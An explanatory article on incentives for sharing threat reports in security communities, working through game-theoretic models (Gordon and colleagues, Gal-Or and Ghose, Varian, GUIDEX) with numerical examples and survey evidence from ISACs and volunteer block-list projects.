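# Incentives for sharing threat reports and software in a security community

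## What a security community shares, and why members hold back

A security community is a group of organisations, people or devices that protect one another by sharing threat reports, detection rules and clean software. A threat report warns others of an attack, a malicious file or address, or a software flaw. A detection rule is a pattern or short piece of code that security software uses to recognise a particular attack. Banks, hospitals and power companies run such communities through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), non-profit membership bodies that collect threat reports from an industry and distribute them within it. A US presidential directive authorised these centers in 1998. Antivirus firms and volunteers also have communities, and some researchers would count groups of household devices as well.

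Sending a threat report has drawbacks for the sender, and most of the benefit goes to other members, so each member has a reason to read everything and send nothing. Economists and computer scientists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have proposed remedies ranging from simple reciprocity to legal duties.

### What members exchange

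The most familiar thing members share is a warning. *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a healthcare sharing group told its members to lock down their systems after attacks on cold storage, one of them at a French blood bank. A good warning also tells the reader what to do. In July 2026, the health industry's ISAC described how an extortion gang was talking its way into single sign-on accounts, where one login opens many applications (SC Media, *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts*, 2026). It advised helpdesks to confirm a caller's identity through a separate channel and never to reset a password during the same call, changes a hospital could make that day even if it had never heard of the gang.

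Malicious internet addresses and file fingerprints are meant for machines. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different string. Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2026), in *Share and benefit*, interviewed 15 security professionals and found that those who share send mainly internet addresses, which go straight onto block lists, and brief threat reports. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors to trace how such information spreads. Each program contacted a unique web domain when run, so traffic to those domains revealed who had passed what to whom. Recipients passed on the domains far more often than the programs. The team then gave the vendors detection rules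 against the weaknesses it had found.

Members can also supply patches, which fix software flaws. Google engineers wrote the fix for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, and the OpenSSL project released it to everyone.

Clean copies of programs matter most to people who cannot reach an official app store. An attacker can take a legitimate app, add malware, repack it and offer it elsewhere. The statistical software R and the package manager Chocolatey guard against this by default by comparing a downloaded file's fingerprint with a published one. *Community-Based Security for the Internet of Things* (Zhu, Rass and Schartner, 2018) proposes that connected devices make this check for one another.

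They had in mind cases like a television locked by ransomware, apparently after someone installed a dubious app. They argued that since attackers already cooperate, defenders might as well. In their community, phones, televisions and other devices warn each other, pass on countermeasures and share copies of apps, and a newcomer compares an app's fingerprints from several members before accepting a copy. The proposal also goes beyond a technical protocol by requiring that the community form so that every member has an incentive to report the threats they discover and to serve as a trusted source of software. Contributing would then be each member's best option, and nobody would have to order it. They describe this goal more fully than how to reach it. For the incentive, they rely on earlier game-theoretic work about networks of intrusion detectors, in which members who only take get tit-for-tat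 treatment.

### What sharing costs and what it returns

Failing to share a threat report can be expensive. In December 2012, thieves who had raised the limits on a handful of bank accounts withdrew $5 million from 4,500 cash machines in one day. *Information-Sharing Challenges in an Intra-Sectorial Environment* (Siboni and Klein, 2016) reports that investigators knew the method almost at once and explained it to the banks that had lost money, but nobody warned the others. A second operation took $40 million. The paper attributes the failure to warn other banks to missing procedures rather than selfishness. Even where procedures exist, members still hold back, mostly because sharing has disadvantages for them.

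Staff time is the most obvious of these. Someone has to work out what happened, remove private details and write up the rest. In Pulsedive's *Sharing, Compared Part 3*, an undated survey of practitioners by a security vendor, the great majority of respondents spent between one and ten hours a week on sharing. That is a burden for a small team but hardly prohibitive. Only 4 of the 15 people whom Reittinger and colleagues interviewed named time as an obstacle.

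Fear of exposure is a much stronger reason to hold back. Fourteen of the 15 distrusted the recipients, because a threat report often reveals that the sender has suffered a breach, and they feared that the news would get out. Many wanted assurance that a community was trustworthy, but did not want anyone in it to know which member had sent what. *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service analysis for the US Congress, adds the fear of losing customers and of a falling share price. As a counterexample, it cites the retailer Target, whose shares rose 19%, more than those of three competitors, in the three months after it disclosed a huge theft of card data in December 2013. One company's share price over one quarter is weak evidence. The Service thought that firms may exaggerate these fears, but that the fears may still be the main reason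 they don't share.

Legal risk also discourages sharing. A threat report can contain personal data, and an exchange among competitors can look like collusion. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the American liability protections for sharers depend on a stopgap that lasts only until 11 December 2026.

The last major reason members hold back is that sharing can help rivals. A firm that shares may give away a lesson that was expensive to learn. The problem is acute for security vendors, because their products are built from the data that others want. Jesus, Bains and Chang observe in *Sharing Is Caring* that feeds of threat data come almost entirely from specialised businesses with a commercial interest in not publishing quickly. The Congressional Research Service points out that firms with similar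 products and technology have the most to learn from each other's threat reports, but are also the most likely to compete. Rivalry does not rule out sharing, though. In October 2014 four competing vendors, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Symantec and Intel Security, announced a joint body called the Cyber Threat Alliance.

Despite these drawbacks, sharing brings some private gains, which go to the contributor and not to the membership at large. If a firm cannot stop an attack by itself, a consultant or the software's developer may be able to once they know about it. Police can start looking for the culprits. The firm may also earn a reputation as a good corporate citizen. Some people interviewed by Reittinger and colleagues wanted payment for their threat reports, or a label that would advertise their efforts to customers.

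Membership also gives firms access to information from government, police and security services that they cannot get elsewhere, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers*, a 2017 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This is a good reason to join, but it encourages firms to contribute only if the community makes access depend on contributions.

The council that represents the ISACs told government auditors that the risks and costs of sharing are "direct and foreseeable", while the benefits are often hard to see. Thirteen of the 15 interviewees doubted that sharing would benefit them.

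### Ten members, one threat report each

As an example of the temptation to hold back, ten members might each obtain one threat report a month. Sharing a report gives each of the other nine a benefit of 1 and leaves the sender worse off by 3, in whatever unit the members use to weigh time and risk. The 3 is the sum of the drawbacks above minus any private gain from sending. If k of the other members share, a member ends the month with k − 3 by sharing and k by holding back.

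| Who shares | Each sharer gets | Each non-sharer gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | – | 60 |
| Nine | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| One | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |

Holding back is better by 3 whatever the others do. If the members choose only once, so that nobody can respond later to what another has done, nobody shares and everyone gets 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own choice: a member who started sharing alone would drop from 0 to −3. Universal sharing is not an equilibrium, since any one member could move from 6 to 9 by holding back, but it is the social optimum, the set of choices that gives the members the largest total payoff. Each shared report raises the other members' payoffs by 9 in total and lowers its sender's by 3, so the group loses 6 for every report withheld.

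The member who collects 9 while the rest share is free riding, which means using what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. Free riding is easy here because the threat reports are a public good, meaning that one member can use a report without using it up and nobody can shut another member out from it. Real communities often can shut people out by sending reports only to members who have paid or contributed, which makes the reports what economists call excludable.

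The example favours sharing in some ways, because it assumes that every report is relevant to all ten members and that no two reports overlap. If each report were worth only 0.3 to each of the other nine members, they would gain 2.7 in total from a report that cost 3 to send, and not sharing would be the social optimum as well as the equilibrium. So a member who holds back is not always making the community worse off. The example also assumes identical members, whereas real members differ in how much they can report. One interviewee from a small organisation told Reittinger and colleagues that such firms capture only "high-level insights in 90% of incidents", while large firms with their own security departments can write a full account of an attack.

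A mechanism is a set of rules about who may do what and who gets or pays what, chosen so that self-interested choices lead to a wanted result. Suppose the community charges every member 4 a month and pays 4 for each report a member sends. If all ten share, each still ends with 9 − 3 + 4 − 4 = 6, but a member who holds back now gets 9 − 4 = 5. Sharing is now better by 1, however many others share.

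Whether the community can run this mechanism depends on two conditions. Budget balance requires the mechanism to collect at least as much as it pays out, and it does, since it collects 40 and pays out at most 40. Voluntary participation requires every member to be at least as well off inside the mechanism as outside it. A member inside gets 6. If the community keeps its reports private, an outsider gets 0, so members stay. If anyone can read the reports, an outsider gets nine of them for free and ends up with 9, so members do better by leaving.

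A worse defect is that the scheme rewards members for inventing reports. A member who invents one collects the payment of 4, avoids the cost of 3 and ends with 9, while an honest member ends with 6. The scheme is therefore incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is each member's best choice, only while every report is genuine.

### Joining, contributing and telling the truth

A mechanism thus has three tasks, and success at one does not bring success at the others.

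New York State found that 60% of large banking organisations belonged to the Financial Services ISAC, but only 25% of small ones did. The fee is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ISAC's tiers ranged from a free one with limited benefits to one at $49,950 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a survey by the vendor Cyware, summarised in Digitalisation World's *Threat intelligence is critical*, only 18% of respondents confirmed that their organisation belonged to an ISAC or similar body. Another 45% did not know, so the true figure may be a good deal higher, but staff probably gain little from a membership they don't know about.

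A security community needs its members to contribute. The food industry's ISAC had members but closed for lack of sharing. Among the 30 vendors that Galloway and colleagues tested, 67% analysed the files they received and 17% shared what they extracted. Most of the others used threat data without passing it on, and four central vendors did much of the redistribution. Not all of this is free riding in the sense of the example, since vendors sell what they extract and some share under commercial agreements, but the effect on everyone downstream is similar. Some of the interviewees who shared in closed groups, over email or chat, said that getting little back slowed the exchange.

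What members contribute also has to be accurate. Siboni and Klein list fear of poor-quality information among the main obstacles to sharing. Poor quality may result from carelessness or from an attack. The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers could subvert automatic sharing and place their own programs on a list of approved software. A member who lies can do more harm than one who shares nothing, and the harm grows with the trust that the others place in the system.

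The tasks also conflict with each other. Paying for threat reports brings in more of them but makes it profitable to invent them. Easy admission brings in more members, but the interviewees who most feared exposure would send their reports only to a closed group.

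## How much members share when nothing rewards them

In the ten-member example, members hold back reports because sending them is a burden. Even without that burden they might still hold back, because a member who receives good reports can put in less effort of its own, and the sender then has less to learn from that member.

### Two firms that learn from each other's spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed this with a model of two firms, each guarding one set of data, such as its customer records. Firm 1 loses L₁ if someone breaches its data, and it spends x₁ on security. It passes a fraction θ₁ of its security information to firm 2, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Firm 2 does likewise, so whatever firm 2 spends also helps firm 1, in proportion to the fraction it shares. Firm 1's probability of a breach, P₁, falls as x₁ or θ₂x₂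 rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimise its expected cost:

P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

It stops spending at the point where one more dollar would cut its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose for now that an outside body fixes both fractions and can enforce them. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of information from the partner protects as well as a dollar of the firm's own, so only the sum x₁ + θ₂x₂ matters. A firm that would spend x* by itself now spends x* minus what it receives. Solving for both firms at once gives

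x₁ = (x₁* − θ₂x₂*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂)

and the mirror image for firm 2. If each firm would spend $100,000 alone and each shares half, each now spends about $66,700 and receives information worth another $33,300. Both are exactly as safe as before, for a third less money.

Sharing can also make a firm safer or less safe, depending on how its own spending and the partner's information combine. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, the probability of a breach is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's spending and y is the information it receives. If a breach would cost the firm 100, it spends 9 when it receives no information and faces a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives information worth 3, it spends only 4 and the chance falls to 5%. In another example, spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. That firm still gains, because it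 saves more on security than it loses on average from the added risk, but the outcome would defeat the purpose of a government program that promotes sharing to make power grids safer.

Each firm now chooses what fraction to share, and each sees the other's choice before either decides how much to spend. If the same two firms can share either half or nothing, their spending in thousands of dollars is as follows.

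| Firm 1 shares | Firm 2 shares | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Nothing | Half | 50 | 100 |
| Half | Nothing | 100 | 50 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 100 | 100 |

Both firms are equally safe in every row, so they care only about what they spend. If both are sharing and firm 1 stops, firm 2 has to raise its spending from 66.7 to 100. Firm 2 still shares, so firm 1 benefits from half of that spending and can cut its own to 50. Sharing hurts the sender here only because it lets the recipient spend less.

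Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only Nash equilibrium is for neither firm to share. Strictly, there is an exception in the table, because a firm whose partner sends nothing pays 100 whether or not it shares, so it has no reason to stop sharing unless sending has some cost.

Even when sharing is enforced, firms spend too little on security. A firm that shares half its information gives its partner 50 cents of protection with every dollar it spends, but it ignores this benefit when it sets its budget. The pair would be better off if either firm spent slightly more.

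Gordon and colleagues propose a remedy for both problems. The sharing centre charges each firm for the other's actual breach losses and refunds a fixed sum equal to the losses the other would expect if both firms shared everything and spent the ideal amounts. Firm 1 then minimises P₁L₁ + x₁ + P₂L₂, less a constant, so it gives its partner's losses the same weight as its own. If both firms behave ideally, charges and refunds cancel out on average. But the centre would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its chance of a breach. Firms that hesitate to admit a breach are unlikely to let it inspect their accounts.

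### When the two firms compete

Gordon and colleagues assumed that a breach at one firm leaves the other's sales unchanged. They pointed out that a firm that profited from its partner's breaches would have another reason to withhold information. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) modelled two firms that compete for customers and found that they share more as competition gets tougher.

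Each firm first chooses its security spending t and the fraction s of its security information that it shares. Then both set prices. A firm sells

q = a − b₁p + b₂p′ + B

where p is its own price and p′ its rival's. The number b₂ measures how readily customers switch between the two, and B is the effect of security on demand:

B = t − m·t′ + d·s′t′ − g

The firm's own spending attracts customers, and some leave if the rival spends more (m). Information from the rival makes customers more confident in the firm (d). The firm loses business when news of the breaches it has shared leaks out (g).

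A firm's own sharing therefore enters its own demand only as a loss, g. It shares anyway because of what happens to prices. Shared information strengthens demand for the rival's product, so the rival raises its price, and the firm can then charge more as well. In a simplified case where leaks cost a firm s² in sales and bring the rival nothing, the best fraction to share is

s = b₂·d·t / (4b₁)

With b₁ = 1, d = 0.5 and t = 4, a firm shares 10% of its information when b₂ is 0.2 and 40% when b₂ is 0.8. If customers never switch, b₂ is 0 and the firm shares nothing, since it has no price war to avoid.

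The formula also shows why spending and sharing reinforce each other. A firm that spends more on security has more worth sharing. When one firm spends or shares more, the other's best response is to do more of both, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model the other firm spends less.

This holds only if customers value the sharing (d is positive) and a firm does not lose too many of them when its rival spends more. If the cost of security grows with each customer served, shared information also lowers the rival's costs, and the rival may cut its prices. When that effect is strong, one firm's sharing leads the other to share less, and the outcome looks more like ordinary free riding.

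Larger firms share more in this model because they spread the same improvement over more sales. This fits New York State's finding that large banks were more than twice as likely as small ones to belong to their industry's ISAC, although large banks also have more staff to handle the reports.

Even with these incentives, firms left to themselves share less than would maximise their joint profit. Joint profit is also too narrow a goal, because it leaves out what customers gain from better security. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to let a sharing centre coordinate its members' security but not their prices. Firms benefit from sharing partly because it softens price competition, so a centre that coordinates security could easily start coordinating prices too.

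Neither paper measured d, and the disagreement depends largely on its value. A bank choosing a security product plausibly cares whether the vendor exchanges information with its rivals. Few hospital patients have heard of an ISAC, so a hospital is probably more like the firms Gordon and colleagues describe.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Members' temptation to hold back also depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. In the total-effort case, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when a whole town builds one wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, as when a wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends only on the largest effort, as if the town had several walls and only the highest mattered.

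Threat reports come in all three kinds. Lists of malicious addresses are close to total effort, because each contributor adds something new. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues note in *Helping hands* (2022) that lists from different sources barely overlap. A patch, or a detection rule for one widespread attack, is a best shot. Once Google's engineers had written a working fix for Heartbleed, a second fix would have added little.

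Keeping a warning about an unpatched flaw secret is a weakest-link problem, because one careless recipient can expose it. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, an American centre that collects reports of security flaws, and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, extended the three cases to any number of members and gave each a private alternative, self-insurance, which means limiting the damage of an attack instead of preventing it. Backups are the usual example. A small case with ten members shows how it works. Each expects to lose 10 if nobody does anything. Full protective effort costs a member 4, and full self-insurance costs 6. A member's total cost is

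10 · (1 − r) · (1 − H) + 4e + 6r

where e is the member's effort and r its self-insurance, both from 0 to 1. H is the protection that the whole community enjoys.

| Case | H | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Average effort | All self-insure, at 6 each | All protect, at 4 each |
| Weakest link | Lowest effort | All protect, at 4 each, or all self-insure, at 6 each | All protect, at 4 each |
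| Best shot | Highest effort | One protects, at 4, and nine pay nothing | The same |

Under total effort, a member who protects pays 4 and raises the average by a tenth, which saves that member only 1. Nobody protects, so each member buys backups for 6, although protection would have cost each of them only 4 if everyone had protected. Larger communities do worse because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own effort.

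In the weakest-link case, members in principle need no reward to protect. If the other nine protect, a member who stops would pay at least 6 instead of 4. Any common level above two-thirds of full effort is also stable, since one member can't raise the minimum alone. But members may doubt one another, and a member who protects while somebody else lapses spends 4 and also loses 10. If each of the other nine has a 5% chance of lapsing, all nine protect only 63% of the time. Protecting then costs 4 + 0.37 × 10 = 7.7 on average, which is more than backups cost. With ten members, backups are cheaper once each of the others has more than about a 2.5% chance of lapsing. With three members, protecting is still cheaper at a 10% chance.

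In the best-shot case, one member's effort protects everyone, but each would prefer that somebody else made it. An equilibrium still exists in which one particular member protects. That member would pay 6 by stopping, and the other nine cannot do better than paying nothing, so nobody gains by changing. Grossklags and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that no equilibrium with protection exists. They reason that identical members who decide simultaneously would all start protecting and then all stop.

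The difficulty is settling who should act. Suppose the members cannot talk and each decides at random whether to act. Acting and waiting are equally attractive when the chance that all nine others wait, multiplied by the loss of 10, equals the cost of 4. Each member then acts just under 10% of the time, and nobody acts in 36% of cases.

Real members differ, and Varian's model shows how much this matters under total effort. Suppose a system works with probability F/(1 + F), where F is the sum of two members' efforts and each unit of effort costs 1. A large member values a working system at 16 and a small one at 9. Alone, the large member would supply 3 units and the small one 2. Together, the large member still supplies 3 and the small one supplies nothing, because 3 units is more than it would have supplied alone. The social optimum is 4 units.

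If the large member can commit first, it does better by contributing nothing. The small member then contributes 2, and the large member's payoff rises from 9 to 10.7 while the system's reliability falls from 75% to 67%. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, by contrast, a firm that moves first shares more to encourage its rival to share.

Grossklags and colleagues also studied attackers who target whichever member has the weakest protection. Members then try to stay slightly better protected than the weakest member, and in nearly all settings they spend more on protection than is socially optimal. In such a community, giving another member a good detection rule could make the giver the next target.

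### What members do when nobody pays them

No Swiss law required firms to share security information when Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues studied the country's national sharing centre for *To share or not to share* (2019). In late 2017 they invited all 424 members of its closed group, senior security managers who had passed background checks, to an anonymous online survey, and 262 answered. Respondents rated statements such as "I frequently share my experience about information security" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaged 2.68, just below neutral. In one analysis, only 12 of 237 respondents had the lowest possible score.

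Members surveyed also said how often they commented on other members' reports, which is how two members of this group make contact before meeting to exchange details. Their average answer was between "rarely" (less than 10% of the times they could have) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

Members who expected others to help them in return shared more often and commented more. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both. Members who expected a financial or career reward, or who trusted that their colleagues' information was useful, shared more often but did not comment more. Hoping for a better reputation made no measurable difference.

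These associations come from one survey of one centre. Respondents may overstate how much they share, and active members were probably more likely to answer, so the true level of sharing may be lower.

Bouwman and colleagues directly counted contributions to the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that published a free block list of malicious web domains. A security specialist at Sophos founded it in March 2020, and over 4,000 people and organisations joined within about three months. Of the 738 members in its group for submitting domains and other technical evidence, only 47 submitted anything, and 10 made 90% of the submissions. On PhishTank, an older volunteer project that collects fraudulent websites, the top ten contributors made 69.9% of submissions. These counts leave out the help that members gave by talking to one another in the coalition's chat channels.

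Most of the domains the volunteers submitted never reached the block list. The organisers normally accepted a domain automatically only if at least ten of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs many security products, had already flagged it as malicious. Of the volunteers' domains, 5.14% met this threshold, and they made up 1.23% of the list. Commercial vendors supplied most of the other domains on the list.

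The check kept false alarms low, but it also filtered out much of what only the volunteers had noticed. Existing defences had already acted against 58.4% of the listed domains when the coalition published them. Among domains related to COVID-19 the figure was 25.1%, so the coalition added more in the area it was founded to cover.

Members in both studies thus shared reports even though Gordon and colleagues' model predicts no sharing, but very few people did most of the measured giving in the coalition. This resembles Varian's case of unequal members, in which whoever cares most does nearly everything. The vendors fit this too, because they already had the data and could pass it on with little effort. Ease also helps to explain the most active volunteers. The two heaviest contributors submitted on a fixed schedule and drew on lists of newly registered domains and public records of website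 certificates, work that a program can largely do.

A member of the coalition told Krebs on Security (2020) that many people were also involved because they were "emotionally attached to the idea of helping". But activity peaked about a week and a half after the founding, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day. In Sophos' *lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020), one of the organisers recalls choosing modest tasks, such as a block list and a weekly advisory, over helping to take down criminal operations, which would have demanded too much of volunteers with limited time.

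Gal-Or and Ghose's explanation, that firms share because it reassures customers, has mixed support. Microsoft and Symantec contributed under their own names, but some other vendors asked to remain anonymous, and an anonymous contribution cannot reassure a vendor's customers.

More recent evidence is limited. Galloway and colleagues' 2026 test of what security vendors pass on is one of the few other direct measurements. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed 18 threat analysts at five organisations with 11 multiple-choice questions, but it describes how the analysts work and does not count what they send.

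### Models without data

This shortage of measurements is also the main criticism of the models. In *Shall we collaborate?*, Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana (2016) say that the difficulty of experimenting with real data is one of the main problems in studying the costs and benefits of sharing, and that most earlier researchers tested their models only analytically. They instead simulated attacks spreading through a network of organisations that depend on each other's services. In their simulation, an organisation that has suffered an attack learns how to resist it and then decides whether to tell the others.

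They offer this as an aid to decisions, not a source of truth, which is fair because the user still has to supply the important numbers. For example, the user sets the cost of sharing by picking a percentage of the organisation's value.

In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to security, and they know of little use of such models in practice. They explain that calculating an equilibrium requires knowing every player's options and preferences, and defenders seldom know an attacker's. This is less of a problem for models of sharing, because their players are usually the members themselves. But to use Gordon and colleagues' formulas, two firms would still need to know how each dollar of spending changes their own and each other's chance of a breach, and firms rarely know that even about themselves.

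Collins and colleagues also defend the approach. All the models they reviewed gave at least partial guidance, and those that used numbers from real sources, such as standard severity scores for software flaws, were more realistic and easier to apply.

Some conclusions also need less data than others. A firm must know the exact shape of its breach probability to tell whether sharing would make it safer, as Gordon and colleagues' contrasting examples show. Firms in their model are tempted to withhold information for a wide range of shapes, as long as firms that receive good information spend less of their own money. Researchers could test whether firms do spend less by tracking their budgets after they join a sharing centre, without fitting the rest of the model. Gal-Or and Ghose's more hopeful result is harder to rely on without measurements, because firms in their model share nothing if customers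 do not reward sharing.

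## Giving help in proportion to help received

A published block list helps people who contributed nothing as much as those who built it. Answers to individual questions, however, are excludable, because the member who answers decides who gets the answer. Members can therefore reserve their answers for people who answer questions from them.

Zhu, Fung and colleagues (2012), in *GUIDEX*, worked out how members of a network of intrusion detectors could give help in proportion to the help they receive. An intrusion detector is a program, such as antivirus software, that watches a computer or a network for signs of attack. Zhu, Rass and Schartner based the incentives in their 2018 proposal for a community of household devices on this work. Zhu, Fung and colleagues had published the basic rule in a shorter 2009 version, *A Game-Theoretical Approach to Incentive Design in Collaborative Intrusion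 Detection Networks*. *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) still describes the general approach, in which members of a network choose their partners and test one another, as the main way for detectors to collaborate.

### One question and its answers

When an antivirus program in GUIDEX finds a suspicious file that matches nothing it knows, it sends the file to its neighbours, the detectors it has agreed to cooperate with. These may be other vendors' products, firewalls, or decoy computers set up to attract attackers. One component translates the request into a format they can all read. Each neighbour handles requests in the order they arrive and replies "positive", "negative" or "unknown".

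The program then has to combine the replies. *Effective Acquaintance Management based on Bayesian Learning for Distributed Intrusion Detection Networks* (Fung, Zhang and Boutaba, 2012) describes one method, which weighs each reply by the neighbour's record. Suppose 10% of such files are attacks. Neighbour 1 catches 80% of attacks, raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless files, and replies "positive". Neighbour 2 catches 50%, has the same false alarm rate, and replies "negative". The odds of an attack start at 1 to 9. The first reply multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 and the second by 0.5/0.9, which brings the probability of an attack to 33%. If a missed attack counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 20, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability is at least 20/(20 + 100), or 17%. The program therefore raises an alarm and suspends the file, and an administrator investigates.

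Some questions are tests whose answers the sender already knows. From the replies, each member calculates a trust value for each neighbour, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how reliable the neighbour is, based on its past behaviour. GUIDEX takes these values as given.

Answering uses computing time and bandwidth, so no member can answer everything. At the start of each day, every member tells each neighbour the smallest and the largest number of questions it wants answered. The neighbour replies with a quota. The others remove any member that exceeds its quota, because flooding a detector with questions is a way to attack it. GUIDEX's main contribution is a rule for setting the quotas.

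### How a member sets its quotas

A member that can answer C questions a day gives each neighbour a quota g, and the quotas may add up to at most C. Each neighbour has stated a minimum m and a maximum r, and g must lie between them. The neighbour's satisfaction is

S = ln(1 + α(g − m)/(r − m)) / ln(1 + α)

which is 0 at the minimum and 1 at the maximum. The designer of the network chooses α, a positive number that determines how quickly satisfaction rises at first. With m = 1, r = 20 and α = 100, a quota of 3 already gives a satisfaction of 0.53, and a quota of 10 gives 0.84. Because of the logarithm, each extra answer adds less than the one before, so a member does better to spread its help than to give everything to one favourite.

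Neighbours do not count equally. Each one's satisfaction has the weight

w = T · h

where T is the neighbour's trust value and h is the number of questions it answers for this member. The member chooses its quotas to make the sum of w · S over all its neighbours as large as possible.

One more answer to a neighbour raises that sum by an amount proportional to

w / (g − m + d), where d = (r − m)/α

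At the best allocation this amount is the same for every neighbour, since otherwise the member could improve the sum by moving an answer from one to another. So g − m + d must be proportional to w. Since the quotas add up to C, it follows that

g = m − d + (w/W) · (C − M + D)

where W, M and D are the sums of w, m and d over all the neighbours. Each neighbour thus gets a small fixed part, m − d, and the member divides the rest of its capacity in proportion to trust times help received. If the formula puts a quota outside a neighbour's stated limits, the member sets it at the limit and divides what remains among the others.

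For example, a member can answer 20 questions a day, and α is 100. Its two neighbours, A and B, each ask for at least 1 answer and at most 20. A has a trust value of 1.0 and answered 15 questions, so its weight is 15. B has a trust value of 0.5 and answered 5, so its weight is 2.5. For both, d is 19/100 = 0.19 and the fixed part is 0.81. The amount to divide is 20 − 2 + 0.38 = 18.38. A gets 0.81 + (15/17.5) × 18.38 ≈ 16.6 answers, and B gets 0.81 + (2.5/17.5) × 18.38 ≈ 3.4. B supplied a quarter of the help but gets 17% of the answers, because its replies are less reliable.

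### Whether the quotas settle

A's and B's own quotas depend on what this member gives them, so all the quotas must be consistent with one another. Zhu and colleagues prove that at least one Nash equilibrium exists. They also show that there is only one if every member uses its full capacity, no quota equals a stated limit, and α is larger than both r/m − 1 and e^(T/λ) − 1 for every pair of neighbours, where λ is the amount by which a member's weighted sum would rise if it could answer one more question.

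The condition on r/m keeps the fixed part of every quota positive. With limits of 1 and 20, α must exceed 19. Without a fixed part, a network in which nobody answered anything could stay that way, since every weight would be 0 and no member would gain, by its own measure, from starting to help.

The condition on λ requires that a member who receives one more answer from a neighbour gives less than one more in return, if λ stays the same. Zhu and colleagues call this easy to meet, because the designer can choose α. But λ itself depends on α, and when their own formula for λ is substituted, the condition becomes

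T · (C − M + D) / W < 1

in which α matters only through the small term D. For neighbour A in the example, the left side is 18.38/17.5, or 1.05. Raising α can bring it down to about 1.03 but no further, so no value of α meets the condition.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. If the member's λ and A's λ are held fixed, each gives the other a positive fixed amount plus a multiple of what it receives. At an equilibrium, the product of the two multiples is always less than 1, which is enough to give the pair a single solution. The whole network has not been proved to have only one equilibrium, because every λ changes with the help its member receives.

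The proofs of convergence have a similar gap. Each member adjusts its λ in small steps, raising it when its quotas exceed its capacity and lowering it when they fall short. If the steps are small enough, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. The quotas also converge if every λ already has its final value. Neither result covers a network in which λ and the quotas change at the same time, so the evidence for convergence in that case comes from simulations.

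### Asking for too much or too little

Members state their own minimum and maximum quotas, so they might lie about them. However, a member who asks for more than it needs gets less help. Satisfaction depends on how far a quota has moved from the minimum towards the maximum, and one more answer moves a neighbour who asked for 40 only about half as far as one who asked for 20. A member deciding whom to help therefore gets more satisfaction for its effort by helping the neighbour who asked for less.

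By the same reasoning, a neighbour can gain by asking for less than it needs. If B needs 20 answers and the rest of the example stays the same, B receives the following.

| Maximum that B states | B receives, α = 20 | B receives, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 (true) | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The gain from understating is limited because nobody receives more than the maximum they state. B does best by stating about 3.6, which is almost exactly what it then receives, and gains 0.7 answers a day if α is 20 or 0.14 if α is 100. In general, the gain is at most (1 − w/W)/α for each unit of understatement. Understating is also risky for B because it cannot use any capacity the member later has to spare.

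A large α therefore discourages lying, but it also weakens the reward for helping, because it leaves members less to divide in proportion to help received. In the example, A gets 17.1 answers with an α of 20 and 16.6 with an α of 100. The difference is small, which favours a large α.

Members could also overstate their minimum. GUIDEX prevents this by setting one limit on the minimum for everybody.

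### What the simulations found

Zhu and colleagues first simulated three members with trust values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, each with a capacity of 20, limits of 1 and 20, and an α of 100. The quotas settled within two or three rounds, and members with higher trust values received more. Solving the allocation rule for these settings shows that the members receive about 7, 19 and 34 answers a day. Each provides 20, so the least trusted member gets back about a third of what it provides. With equal trust values, each would receive 20.

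Zhu and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by having questions arrive at random and members estimate the help they were getting by counting answers. The quotas settled at the same equilibrium. They also ran both versions with an α of 10, although their conditions require α to exceed 19, and greater trust and capacity still brought more help. The conditions are thus sufficient for good behaviour but probably not necessary.

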